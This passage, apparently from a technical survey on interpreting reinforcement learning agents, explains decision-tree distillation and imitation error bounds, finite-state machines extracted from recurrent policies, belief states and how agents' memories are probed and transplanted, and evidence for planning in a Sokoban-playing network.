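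The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to reach the perfect score of 21, while DAgger's needed 7,967. The teacher played from images, but the tree received a short list of numbers such as the ball's position and velocity. The tree therefore can't explain how the network locates the ball.

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can prove things about them. In a simplified version of Pong, both the network and a 31-node tree averaged the maximum score over 50 test runs. A solver then searched for starting positions from which the tree could lose and found one near the edge of the screen, where the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. After the researchers fixed this by adding a node, the solver proved that the tree never loses under the game's assumptions. The network didn't fail from the same position, but the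 proof doesn't cover the network, so the researchers couldn't tell whether it failed from others.

### Why agreement at each step can mislead

Researchers often report a student's *fidelity*, the share of recorded states in which it picks the teacher's action. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026), for example, measures it on 20,000 held-out pairs of states and actions. A fidelity of 99% sounds excellent. But if mistakes are independent, the chance that a run of 100 steps contains none is

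$$0.99^{100}\approx 0.37$$

so nearly two runs in three contain at least one. In practice, mistakes are rarely independent. If they all fall in the same few runs, as many as 99% of runs could match throughout. If every run contains exactly one, none would match. The average over steps is the same in each case, so it helps to report the share of complete runs that match too.

A few disagreements can also matter far more than the rest. In the ten-step corridor with one cue, a student with no memory could walk forward nine times and then always turn left. It agrees with the teacher on every step before the junction and on half the turns, so its fidelity is 95%, but its expected return is 0.5, no better than guessing.

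Bastani and colleagues construct an example in which the student with higher fidelity to the teacher performs worse at the task. The teacher walks left along a row of states, then steps down to collect a reward of, say, 30. One student always goes left, so it differs from the teacher only in the state where it should step down, and it earns nothing. The other always goes right and collects a reward of 29.5 at the far end, although it disagrees with the teacher in every state before the last. Neither student is a good guide to both what the teacher achieves and how it does so.

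### How errors grow with the length of a run

Ross and colleagues give bounds on how much worse a student can do than its teacher over *T* steps, when each step costs between 0 and 1. Let *J* be the expected total cost of a run, and let ε be the student's probability of choosing a different action from the teacher. If we measure ε on the states the *teacher* visits, then

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+T^{2}\varepsilon$$

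The bound contains *T*² because the student can make its first mistake at any of *T* steps, and that mistake can lead to unfamiliar states where it keeps making mistakes for the remaining steps. The bound is tight, meaning that on some tasks the loss does grow this way.

If we measure ε on the states the *student* visits, the bound becomes

$$J(\text{student})\le J(\text{teacher})+uT\varepsilon$$

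where *u* is the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. To see why, let the student control the first step of a run and the teacher the rest, then let the student control the first two steps, and so on. Each additional step adds at most *u*, and only if the two disagree there. For *T* = 100 and ε = 0.001, the first bound allows an extra cost of 10. The second allows 0.2 if a mistake costs two steps, as when the corridor agent steps back.

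The second bound is linear in *T* only if *u* doesn't grow with *T*, so the teacher must be able to recover quickly from a mistake. If one wrong step forfeits every later reward, *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is quadratic again. The student must also be able to reach a low error on the states it visits, and a small tree may be unable to.

VIPER's weighting is meant for tasks where a single wrong action can lose much of the reward. For a general version of the method, Bastani and colleagues prove a bound that stays linear as long as the student is accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most reward. The proof requires a convex loss function, which rules out decision trees, so with trees VIPER is a heuristic that works well in tests.

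*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that the loss can also grow linearly for students trained only on the teacher's states. The result requires a deterministic teacher that follows the same rule at every step, and a student trained to maximise the probability it gives to the teacher's actions. It also assumes that the set of possible students includes an exact copy of the teacher. A small tree usually can't copy a network exactly, so the result doesn't apply in this form to most students that are simple enough to read.

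With continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a wheel, the loss can be much worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that a smooth, deterministic student trained only on the teacher's runs can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems where disturbances die out. This theorem doesn't cover ordinary trees, because their output jumps from one value to another. But Simchowitz and colleagues also show that if disturbances can grow, no kind of student avoids exponential error on every such task.

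Someone explaining a trained network can usually avoid the problem, because the network can supply an action for any state the student reaches. Kohler and colleagues found that DAgger produced better students than training on the teacher's runs alone, in simple control tasks and on simulated robots.

### Which tasks a small student can handle

Kohler and colleagues trained about 40,000 student policies of several kinds, including trees, linear formulas and small networks. On classic control tasks such as MountainCar, the students almost always matched their teachers. On simulated robots, and on Atari games where the student received a list of objects instead of pixels, students scored lower than their teachers on average, even with the best training method. Small networks tended to score highest on classic control, and trees on Atari.

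Tree size also varies widely between tasks. VIPER balanced the pole in CartPole perfectly with a tree of just 3 nodes. On HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot must run, its tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, against 4,189 for its teacher. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) tested trees with 3 to 31 decision nodes, and the larger ones approached the network's reward over 14 days of held-out data.

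A person can follow a single decision through a tree with thousands of nodes but cannot hold the whole policy in mind. The trees in the multi-agent study had about 1,800 decision nodes at a depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a depth of 20, where following one decision takes at most 20 comparisons. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that VIPER's deep trees always give the rules behind an action but are too large for a person to work through. Some of that size may be unnecessary, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) removes branches from distilled trees step by step to make them easier to read.

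Programs can be more compact than trees because they can repeat steps and reuse results. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to search for a program that approximates a given policy. This approach was competitive with an existing method on grid-world tasks and needed fewer samples.

### Finite-state machines for agents with memory

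A tree that receives only the current observation can't imitate an agent that relies on memory, but a *finite-state machine* can, because its next state depends on both its current state and the observation. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. In the type called a Moore machine, each state has one action attached.

For the ten-step corridor, a machine needs four states besides its starting state. The cue moves it into one of two states whose action is "forward", and it stays there through the blank squares. At the junction, it moves from one of these states to "turn left" and from the other to "turn right". The two forward states produce the same action, but they can't be merged because they record different cues and lead to different turns.

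A recurrent network has no such list of states, since its memory is a set of continuous numbers. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) convert this memory into discrete codes. They train a small network to encode the recurrent state in units that can only be −1, 0 or 1, and to reconstruct the state from that code. They train another to do the same for the features the agent extracts from each observation. They then insert both networks into the agent, so that its recurrent state and observation features have to pass through the codes. If the agent now plays worse, they train the combined network further to match the original agent's action probabilities.

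Next, they run this network and record every code that occurs and every transition between codes. With 64 units there are 3<sup>64</sup> possible codes for the recurrent state, but in Pong only 380 occurred. Finally, a standard algorithm merges states whose differences don't affect behaviour. The table shows the results for six Atari games with one setting of the code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | States before merging | States after merging | Machine's score |
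|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 380 | 4 | 21 |
| Freeway | 21 | 1 | 1 | 21 |
| Bowling | 60 | 49 | 33 | 60 |
| Boxing | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 100 |
| Breakout | 773 | 1,898 | 8 | 423 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,495 | 8 | 1,335 |

The machines scored the same before and after merging, so the drops in score in Breakout and Space Invaders came from the codes. In Breakout, the player has to press a button to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks, and the machine never did. The codes reconstructed such rare moments poorly.

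Koul and colleagues also tested the method on small tasks with known answers, designed to require memory, observations or both. The machine was exactly right in 11 of 12 cases. For the Atari games, they concluded that the Pong agent needed no memory, because each observation led to the same action whatever the machine's previous state. The Bowling and Freeway machines played a fixed sequence of actions regardless of what was on the screen.

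These machines are built from the network's own activations, so they start out closer to it than a tree does, but each stage weakens that connection. In Breakout, inserting the codes cut the score from 773 to 32, and further training raised it to 423, so the machine describes a network that has partly relearned the game. Merging then keeps only the distinctions needed to reproduce the behaviour, so two networks that behave identically can end up with the same small machine even if they store different information.

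### Testing what the branches are for

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found the merged machines hard to interpret. In Pong, frames that looked quite different to a person led to the same state. They went back to the larger machines and simplified only their drawings, for example by replacing a long chain of states with a single arrow. This left the *decision points*, where the next state depends on the observation. A Bowling machine with 630 states had only five decision points.

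They then tested whether these decisions mattered. At each decision point, they removed the branches one at a time, starting with the least used, and sent the machine down the most common branch instead. If the score didn't drop, they left the branch out. In all seven Atari games, this removed every decision point without lowering the score. One Space Invaders machine went from 102 decision points to none and still scored 1,820. The games were deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions could play them well.

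In one Pong machine, the only decision point came at the start of each round and led to one of three sequences of moves. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds, and one of the three sequences worked for every round. A saliency map would correctly highlight the ball here, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the agent was tracking it to hit it.

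Before pruning, most of the original networks' machines did branch on observations, so the observations affected what the agents did even though they weren't needed for the score. In Pong, one analysis produced a machine that needs only the current frame, and the other produced one that needs only its place in a sequence. Both play perfectly, because in a deterministic game either the frame or the step number can be enough to determine the next move. To find out which one a network uses, we would have to change the game or the recurrent state and see how the network responds.

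Results differed in tasks with random variation. The machines for CartPole and Acrobot each kept two decision points, and these made sense. The CartPole machine, for example, switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold. Two machines for landing a spacecraft kept 184 and 230 decision points, too many to summarise. When Danesh and colleagues added randomness to the Atari games, different runs produced mostly different states and no readable machine. They suggest that either the method is inadequate or the networks store many separate patterns.

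*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents Lexpop, a method that trains a recurrent network on a partially observable task and then builds a finite-state controller from samples of the network's behaviour, without looking inside the network. The controller can choose its actions and its next memory state at random, with fixed probabilities. The purpose is to obtain a policy whose expected return can be calculated from the rules of the task, which is possible because the task and the controller both have a finite number of states. The network's own return has to be estimated from simulations. On problems with many states, Lexpop outperformed leading methods that plan directly from the task's rules. The calculated return is a guarantee about the controller, and applies to the network only as far as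 the two behave alike.

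## What the agent remembers

An agent *remembers* something about the past if it can no longer observe it, carries that information in its recurrent state, and would act differently later if the state held different information. The corridor agent remembers the cue, because it turns the other way if an experimenter patches in the recurrent state from a run with the opposite cue.

A recurrent state can also contain information that never affects an action, such as the trace of the lamp that the wall-hugging agent may keep until the junction. A probe would find the trace, but it isn't a memory in this sense. Information that an agent leaves in its surroundings and uses later isn't one either. The wall-hugging agent stores the lamp's colour in its own position, and some language-model agents save notes to files. Erasing the recurrent state doesn't remove that information, so a researcher has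 to move the agent or blank the file to test for it.

An agent with unreliable observations does better to combine them into an estimate of how likely each hidden situation is than to remember them exactly.

### The belief state

The belief state is that estimate done perfectly. Let *b*(*s*) be the probability of hidden state *s*, given everything the agent has observed and done so far. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, give the rule for updating it after the agent takes action *a* and receives observation *o′*. For a finite number of states, it is

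$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o'\mid s')\sum_{s}T(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o'\mid s'')\sum_{s}T(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

Here *T*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* turns state *s* into *s′*, and *O*(*o′* | *s′*) is the probability of observing *o′* in state *s′*. The sum in the numerator is the predicted probability of *s′* after the action. The factor in front of it weights that probability by how likely the new observation is in *s′*, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

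Suppose the exit of a maze is in the left or right arm with equal probability and never moves. The agent passes two signs, each of which independently points to the correct arm 80% of the time, and both point left. After the first sign, the belief in "left" is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.2\times0.5}=0.8$$

and after the second it is

$$\frac{0.8\times0.8}{0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2}=\frac{0.64}{0.68}\approx0.94$$

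If the second sign had pointed right, the belief would have gone back to 0.5.

Now suppose the exit has a 10% chance of switching arms between the two signs. The belief of 0.8 falls to 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 before the agent reaches the second sign. It then rises to 0.92 if that sign points left, or falls to 0.42 if it points right. A belief of 0.42 slightly favours the right arm, because the newer sign is less likely to be out of date. So even an agent with perfect memory gives less weight to old evidence when the world can change.

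An agent that has the belief state doesn't need the history behind it. The expected return of any plan is an average over the possible hidden states, weighted by their probabilities, and the history affects only those weights. The agent can also calculate its next belief from the current one, its next action and its next observation. Lambrechts and colleagues can therefore write the best achievable action value as a function of the belief and the action alone. The argument assumes that the state includes everything that affects future observations and rewards.

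The most likely state may not be enough to explain an agent's decision. In a standard test called the Tiger task, one of two doors hides a treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a penalty of 100. The agent can listen for a hint about where the tiger is, at a penalty of 1. If hints are right 80% of the time, then after one hint the expected reward for opening the better door is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the agent should listen again. If a second hint agrees with the first, the expected reward rises to about 3.5, even though the most likely location of the treasure hasn't changed.

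But an agent rarely needs the whole belief. If the exit never moves, the agent only has to track how many more signs have pointed left than right. After the last sign, it only needs to remember the direction, since it will turn left whether its belief is 0.8 or 0.94. It can also ignore anything that affects neither its rewards nor what it needs to work out later, such as the colour of the walls.

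### How closely trained agents track beliefs

Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether agents learn to track beliefs without being explicitly trained to. They trained agents with five types of recurrent network to estimate action values in several T-mazes and in Mountain Hike, a task with a continuous range of states. The researchers calculated the exact belief in the T-mazes and approximated it in Mountain Hike with a large sample of possible states.

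At intervals during training, they estimated the *mutual information* between the recurrent state **h** and the belief *b*:

$$I(\mathbf h;b)=\mathbb E\left[\log\frac{p(\mathbf h,b)}{p(\mathbf h)\,p(b)}\right]$$

The mutual information between the recurrent state and the belief is 0 if the recurrent state reveals nothing about the belief. In the corridor with one reliable cue, it is 1 bit if the recurrent state preserves the cue perfectly. The researchers couldn't calculate it directly for their agents, so they trained a separate network to find a lower bound.

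As the agents learned, the mutual information rose for the hidden variables that mattered to the task and fell for those that didn't. Network types that reached higher mutual information also earned higher returns. The fall is evidence that the networks were not simply accumulating everything they observed, because then they would not have lost information about the irrelevant variables. But mutual information includes any statistical dependence, however hard it would be for the rest of the network to use, and Lambrechts and colleagues did not test whether changing that information would change the agent's actions.

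Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) made a stricter comparison in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*. They used *meta-training*, in which a hidden feature of the task, such as a coin's bias, changes from one run to the next, so the network has to work it out again each time. In ten tasks, networks learned to predict the next observation from their prediction errors. In the other four, agents trained by reinforcement learning chose between two slot machines. Each run lasted 20 steps.

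The researchers chose these tasks because they could calculate the *Bayes-optimal* solution, the one that does best on average given what is known about how the tasks vary. For example, the optimal predictor of coin flips only has to count heads and tails. After training, the networks behaved almost indistinguishably from the optimal solution.

To compare how the recurrent agent and the optimal agent worked, Mikulik and colleagues gave both the same inputs. They trained one small network to convert the recurrent agent's state into the optimal agent's memory, and another to do the reverse. They then measured how accurate each conversion was and how much an agent's output changed when the converted memory replaced its own.

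Converting the trained network's memory into the optimal agent's worked well by both measures. In the other direction, the converted memory didn't always produce the right output. Mikulik and colleagues think this is because the trained networks store more than they need. The sequences heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the same counts, so the optimal predictor ends up in the same state after both. The trained network may end up in a different state after each, and the counts alone aren't enough to determine which.

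In the slot-machine tasks, the conversion was often about as accurate on untrained networks as on trained ones. This is probably because a large recurrent network with random weights ends up in a different state after almost every history. Its state then amounts to a complete record of its inputs, and a flexible enough converter can calculate the belief from that record. Being able to decode a belief from a trained agent is therefore weak evidence that the agent calculates the belief, unless decoding works less well on an untrained network.

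### Acting optimally without a compact belief

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Hou and colleagues, 2025) extended this comparison to agents trained by reinforcement learning on six kinds of task, including the Tiger task. The study compared conventional agents, which learn only from reward, with agents whose memory learns by predicting the next observation and reward. In both kinds of agent, the recurrent state passes through a narrow layer before the agent chooses an action. The table shows the average squared errors in converting between that layer and the belief, multiplied by 100.

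| Task | Reading the belief from the layer: conventional | Reading the belief from the layer: predictive | Rebuilding the layer from the belief: conventional | Rebuilding the layer from the belief: predictive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two slot machines | 5.41 | 1.77 | 5.38 | 0.81 |
| Tiger, hints 80% reliable | 0.08 | 0.31 | 8.04 | 2.92 |
| Tiger that can move, hints 80% reliable | 0.04 | 0.10 | 6.27 | 1.78 |
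| Slot machines with an "oracle" | 6.45 | 0.08 | 51.29 | 2.33 |

Both kinds of agent came close to the best possible return in the first three tasks. In the two Tiger tasks, the belief was at least as easy to decode from the conventional agent's layer as from the other agent's. But the belief was not enough to rebuild the conventional agent's layer accurately, so that layer also contained other information. A researcher who only decoded the belief would correctly conclude that the conventional agent has a belief state, but would miss the rest of its memory.

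In the predictive agents, the compact belief appeared only in the narrow layer. Their recurrent states, like those of the conventional agents, were not compact. In the task with two slot machines, rebuilding the recurrent state from the belief gave an error of 21.37 for predictive agents and 11.43 for conventional ones.

The last task has eleven slot machines. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh, the oracle, pays at most 1, but the amount reveals which machine pays 5. Conventional agents learned to try the oracle first but didn't use its information consistently. Predictive agents learned the optimal strategy of trying the oracle once and then staying with the machine it indicated.

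Kuo and colleagues also trained agents on the moving-tiger task with hints that were right 70% of the time and tested them with hints that were right 80% of the time. The predictive agents' average return was −15.9, close to the best possible, and the conventional agents' was −25.6. Kuo and colleagues attribute this gap to the predictive agents' better memories. But the conventional agents had not come close to the best possible return in training either, so they may simply have learned the task less well. Learning to predict made the agents' memories easier to interpret, but training took 30–40% longer.

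### Finding the way without seeing

The tasks described so far are small enough for researchers to calculate the perfect memory. In larger tasks, they have to work out what an agent remembers by decoding its recurrent state, erasing it or passing it to another agent. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (Wijmans, Savva and colleagues, 2023) uses all three methods.

The agents were trained to navigate 3D scans of real houses without vision. At each step, an agent receives the goal's position and its own position and heading, all relative to where it started. It can move forward 25 cm, turn 10 degrees or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 20 cm of the goal in at most 2,000 steps. It gets no information about where the walls are and has no collision sensor.

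In unfamiliar houses, these agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time. The researchers also scored how direct the routes were. A score of 100 meant always taking the shortest path, and any failed run counted as 0. The blind agents scored 62.9, compared with 83.0 for an agent with a depth camera. A simple program that heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits scored 46.0, even though the researchers gave it the direction to turn at each wall.

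To test how far back the agents' memory reached, the researchers rebuilt the recurrent state at every step from only the last *k* observations, starting from a state of all zeros. With *k* = 1, the agents almost never succeeded. Their performance improved until *k* reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent travels 89 metres on average.

Some of the performance loss at small *k* could come from the network receiving states unlike those in its training, a problem that also affected the CartPole networks tested this way. Wijmans and colleagues therefore trained other agents with a fixed limit on *k* from the start. The largest limit they could train was 256 steps, and agents with that limit still did worse than agents with unlimited memory. Unfamiliar states can't explain that result, so it is better evidence that remembering more than 256 steps helps in the task.

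The researchers then used a linear probe on the recurrent state to detect whether the agent's last action had ended in a collision. The probe was 98% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing, and 96% accurate when it used only 10 of the 3,072 activations. The network can't identify a collision from the current observation alone, because it has to compare its position with the previous one and take account of the action. An untrained network might contain the same information, but a linear probe would have more trouble extracting it than the flexible converters that Mikulik and colleagues used. The probe's success therefore suggests that training made collisions explicit in the recurrent state. The agents plausibly use this information, since they spend most of their time following walls, but the probe doesn't test whether they do.

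Wijmans and colleagues also decoded floor plans from the recurrent state, which showed in surprising detail where the agent could walk. But a decoder that receives only the agent's path could probably draw much of the plan, because any spot the agent has passed through must be free space and rooms tend to have regular shapes. The decoded plans would show that the agent has stored a map of the house only if they were more accurate than plans drawn from the path alone.

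### Passing a memory to another agent

Wijmans and colleagues let a blind agent travel from a starting point to a goal, then transplanted its recurrent state into a second one. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant, both on the same journey and on the return journey. It also took shortcuts, usually skipping the first agent's dead ends and detours.

The researchers explain the shortcuts by showing that the recurrent state keeps what is relevant to reaching the goal and loses the detours. They call its contents a map, defined as a spatial representation that makes behaviour such as shortcuts possible, and the results fit that definition. But people usually expect a map to be useful for reaching other places too, and a memory that loses the detours may not help an agent reach a room off the main route. A memory of an efficient route and the space around it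 would explain the shortcuts just as well.

The second agent has its own network, so its success after the transplant shows only that the first agent's recurrent state contains information useful for navigation. The first agent may not have used all of it. Patching the state into another run of the same agent would test more directly whether the first agent uses this information.

The table shows what each kind of test can establish if it gives a clear result.

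| Result | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe works on the trained agent's recurrent state but not on its current observation or an untrained network | The information was still in view, or any recurrent network would have made it as easy to read | Whether the agent uses it |
| Erasing the recurrent state changes later actions | The agent could act the same way using only what it can still observe | Which information mattered, and whether the network malfunctioned |
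| Transplanting the state from another run makes the same agent act as it did in that run | The change in behaviour was only a malfunction | Which part of the transplanted state caused the change |

If a probe works equally well on an untrained network, its success on the trained agent is weaker evidence of a memory. The trained agent may still depend on the information, and erasing or transplanting its state can determine whether it does.

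Transplanting a whole recurrent state transfers everything the agent has carried forward, so the choice of runs matters. To test whether a navigating agent remembers a blocked door, an experimenter should use two runs with the same start, goal and path that differ only in whether the agent found the door blocked. If the agent avoids the door after a transplant from the run in which it was blocked, memory of the door is a much better explanation than it would be if the state had come from a run in a different house.

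### How recurrent networks forget

An agent's recurrent state has a limited number of activations, so over a long run the agent has to lose some of what it observed. Two papers from 2026 explain how this can happen. One is mainly theoretical, and the other studies small networks that were trained to repeat their inputs and are not agents.

*Linear recurrent networks* calculate the next recurrent state by multiplying the current one by a set of weights and adding the processed input. In *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) examine why these networks work well in partially observable tasks even though the belief update involves division and isn't linear.

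Taking logarithms resolves much of the puzzle, because it turns multiplication of the odds into addition, which a linear memory can do. In the example with two signs, each left sign multiplies the odds in favour of "left" by 4, which adds about 1.39 to their logarithm. Two signs give 2.77, which corresponds to odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. Zhao and colleagues prove that a linear memory can reproduce the exact belief if the hidden state follows a fixed rule with no randomness. They extend this to some tasks where the agent's actions affect the hidden state, but the weights must then depend on the action.

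If the hidden state can also change at random, old evidence has to fade. For rare random changes, they construct a memory of the form

$$\mathbf w_k=(1-\delta)\,P\,\mathbf w_{k-1}+\delta\,\boldsymbol\ell_k$$

when the regular changes only rearrange the states. The vector **w**<sub>k</sub> contains a score for each possible state at step *k*, and *P* moves the scores around as the hidden state changes in its regular way. The vector **ℓ**<sub>k</sub> contains the logarithm of how likely the new observation is in each state. The setting δ determines how quickly old evidence fades. If it is too small, the memory is slow to notice a change, and if it is too large, the memory reacts too strongly to a single misleading observation.

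When the chance of a random change is proportional to a small number ε, the state with the highest score is wrong at a rate proportional to ε log(1/ε). This expression is about 0.046 for ε = 0.01 and 0.007 for ε = 0.001. No memory can make the error shrink faster as ε approaches 0. But the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them, although Zhao and colleagues report that their constructed memory worked well for an agent in a small game.

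Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal superposition and feature geometry of RNNs under memory demands*, studied what networks actually learn when they have too little room. They trained small recurrent networks to output each input again after a delay of *k* steps. For a linear recurrent network, the state at time *t* is

$$\mathbf h_t=\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}W_h^{\,s}\,W_x\,x_{t-s}$$

where *W<sub>x</sub>* puts an input into the recurrent state and *W<sub>h</sub>* transforms that state at every step. An input that is *s* steps old has gone through *W<sub>h</sub>* *s* times, so the network represents the same input differently as it gets older. A probe trained on two-step-old inputs may therefore fail on five-step-old inputs that the network still stores. For a similar reason, the study of interrupted drones fitted new probes after each interruption.

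The linear networks forgot gradually. With two units, each step rotated the stored input and shrank it, so it spiralled towards zero. If each step kept 80% of its size, about 11% would remain after ten steps. Networks that set negative activations to zero could forget abruptly, by making an input's contribution negative as soon as it stopped being useful.

Such networks can also store inputs in a form that has no effect on the output layer until it is time to repeat them. When inputs were rare, the networks stored almost everything they held in this form. Similarly, the corridor agent's cue is in memory but does not affect its current output while the agent is still walking forward.

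In another experiment, a network with only two units received five inputs at each step, some weighted more heavily than others in training. With no delay, it represented all five. With a delay of one step it kept the three most important, and with a delay of three steps only the most important one. Sharma and colleagues describe this as all-or-none, because storing an input for only part of the delay barely helps the network.

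Most of these networks had only two units, and the analysis assumes that inputs are rare and independent of one another. The best-performing networks with 100 units and 75 inputs showed the same storage pattern, but they still only had to repeat their inputs. An agent usually has to combine observations, and its own actions affect what it observes next. The navigation agents also forgot their detours and kept what they needed to reach the goal, though it isn't clear whether they lacked the capacity to store the rest or training gave them no reason to keep it.

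## Plans inside a Sokoban-playing network

An agent's recurrent state can also contain information about its future. The corridor agent carries the cue to the junction, but there is no evidence that it represents the turn before it gets there. An agent that plans would represent moves it hasn't made yet and work out where they lead before choosing the next one.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for this in a model-free agent. They set three conditions for planning:

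1. The agent forms plans, which are sequences of possible future actions.
2. It evaluates them by predicting their consequences.
3. The plans influence what it does.

Here, a *plan* is a represented sequence of possible future actions that the agent evaluates by their predicted consequences and that influences what it does. Older definitions also required an explicit model of the environment, like the one that the game-playing agent MuZero searches to choose its moves, so they excluded model-free agents. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and allow any way of predicting consequences.

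The second condition is the hardest to test. A network that represents its next ten moves without checking where they lead predicts its own behaviour but does not plan. Planning therefore requires more than *look-ahead*, which is the use of information about future moves or states to choose the present action. Researchers have found look-ahead in a chess-playing network.

### The game and the network

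In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes until every box stands on a target. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond is free. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and a single wrong move can make a level unsolvable. Bush and colleagues used levels with four boxes and four targets on an 8 × 8 grid. The agent sees the whole board and nothing happens by chance, so the difficulty lies in choosing the right moves in the right order.

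*An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) introduced this type of network, called a DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). The aim was to see whether ordinary model-free training could produce planning, so the network has no built-in planning algorithm. Each of its three layers keeps 32 grids of activations, called *channels*. The grids have the same dimensions as the board, so each square has 32 activations per layer. To update a square, a layer combines the activations of that square and its eight neighbours, using the same small block of weights, called a *kernel*, everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a *tick*. The activations then carry over to the next move as the recurrent state.

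DRC agents play better if they get extra time before their first move. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports that six extra steps of computation raised the share of medium-difficulty levels solved from 76.6% to 81.3%, and of hard levels from 42.8% to 49.7%. This improvement would be expected if the agents plan, but a network that doesn't plan might also benefit from extra time.

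### What rules without a plan would predict

A network could learn thousands of rules that link board patterns to good moves, such as pushing a box along a clear line to a target or keeping boxes out of corners. We need results that such rules would not produce before we can conclude that the network plans.

A network can solve many levels without planning if it has learned enough rules. A probe could also predict the later moves of a network that doesn't plan. In a game without chance, the board and the policy largely determine the rest of the run, so a sufficiently detailed description of the board could be enough to predict it. Extra time could help a network that only applies rules, too. Information mostly spreads from one square to its neighbours, so the network may need several ticks before a distant wall can affect its choice.

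The predictions of the two accounts differ more clearly if an experimenter changes how the network represents a later move. Suppose the network represents that the agent will walk through a certain passage in ten steps, and the experimenter overwrites this with "never". If the representation is a by-product of the rules, the agent should play as before or start to play badly. If it belongs to a plan, the agent should take another route that still solves the level. A planning network should also drop a route because the route fails, so if the experimenter hides the failure from the network, it should keep the route.

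### Decoding the agent's routes

Bush and colleagues trained a DRC for 250 million steps and probed it for two facts about every square:

- from which side the agent will next step onto the square, if it ever does
- in which direction the agent will next push a box off the square, if it ever does

The possible answers to each question are the four directions and "never". The researchers found the correct answers by watching the rest of the run. The answers change during the run. For example, once a box has left a square, the answer for that square refers to the next box that passes through, or becomes "never" if none does.

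Each probe reads the activations of one layer at one square, so with 32 activations and five possible answers it has only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 runs and tested them on 1,000 runs of other levels. Plain accuracy is misleading here because the agent never visits many of the squares. If the correct answer were "never" 90% of the time, a probe that always predicted "never" would be 90% accurate. The researchers therefore used the *macro F1 score*, which is the average of a separate score for each of the five answers. Each score combines how often the probe is right when it predicts that answer with how many of the true cases it finds. The probe that always predicts "never" would score 0.95 for that answer and 0 for the others, for an average of 0.19.

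Probes on the network's activations did far better than similar probes on the raw board. They did almost as well with the activations for one square as with those for a 3 × 3 block, whereas the raw-board probes improved considerably with the larger block. So the network represents what will happen at a square mainly in the activations for that square. However, the raw-board probes receive only one square or its immediate surroundings, while the network has processed the whole board. The comparison therefore shows that the network has combined information from elsewhere on the board into something like a route, but not that it uses the route.

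### How the decoded routes develop

The researchers drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows. The arrows mostly form connected paths from boxes to particular targets, and they often cover a complete solution early in the run. The paths also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle. Arrows for the agent's movement are wrong more often than arrows for the boxes.

The arrows, drawn after each tick, show routes growing forwards from boxes, backwards from targets, and in several places at once. In one level, the first route takes a box down into a short corridor, where it would block the agent from reaching another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route replaces this one. In other levels, two boxes first have routes to the same target, then one gets a route to a different target.

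Bush and colleagues present these pictures as qualitative evidence, and many come from levels they designed to make the routes easy to see. The pictures show that routes can develop this way, but not how often they do. They also do not establish whether the second condition is met. A longer route might replace a shorter one because the network has detected that the shorter one fails, but the same pictures would appear if the first tick produced a crude guess and later ticks produced a better one without checking the first.

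The tests on unfamiliar boards are qualitative too. The network formed routes from boxes to targets on boards with five or six boxes and on boards without an agent, and it changed the routes when a new wall blocked the way. It evidently builds routes even when there is no agent to follow them. On some of these boards the route later vanished, which the researchers can't explain.

In a more systematic test of 1,000 runs, the researchers held the agent still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks, and probed the network after each tick. The macro F1 score rose for both kinds of arrow. Bush and colleagues interpret this as the plan improving. However, the score measures how well the arrows match what the agent goes on to do, so a bad plan would also score well if the agent followed it. The result does show that the network keeps working on its route while the agent stands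 still.

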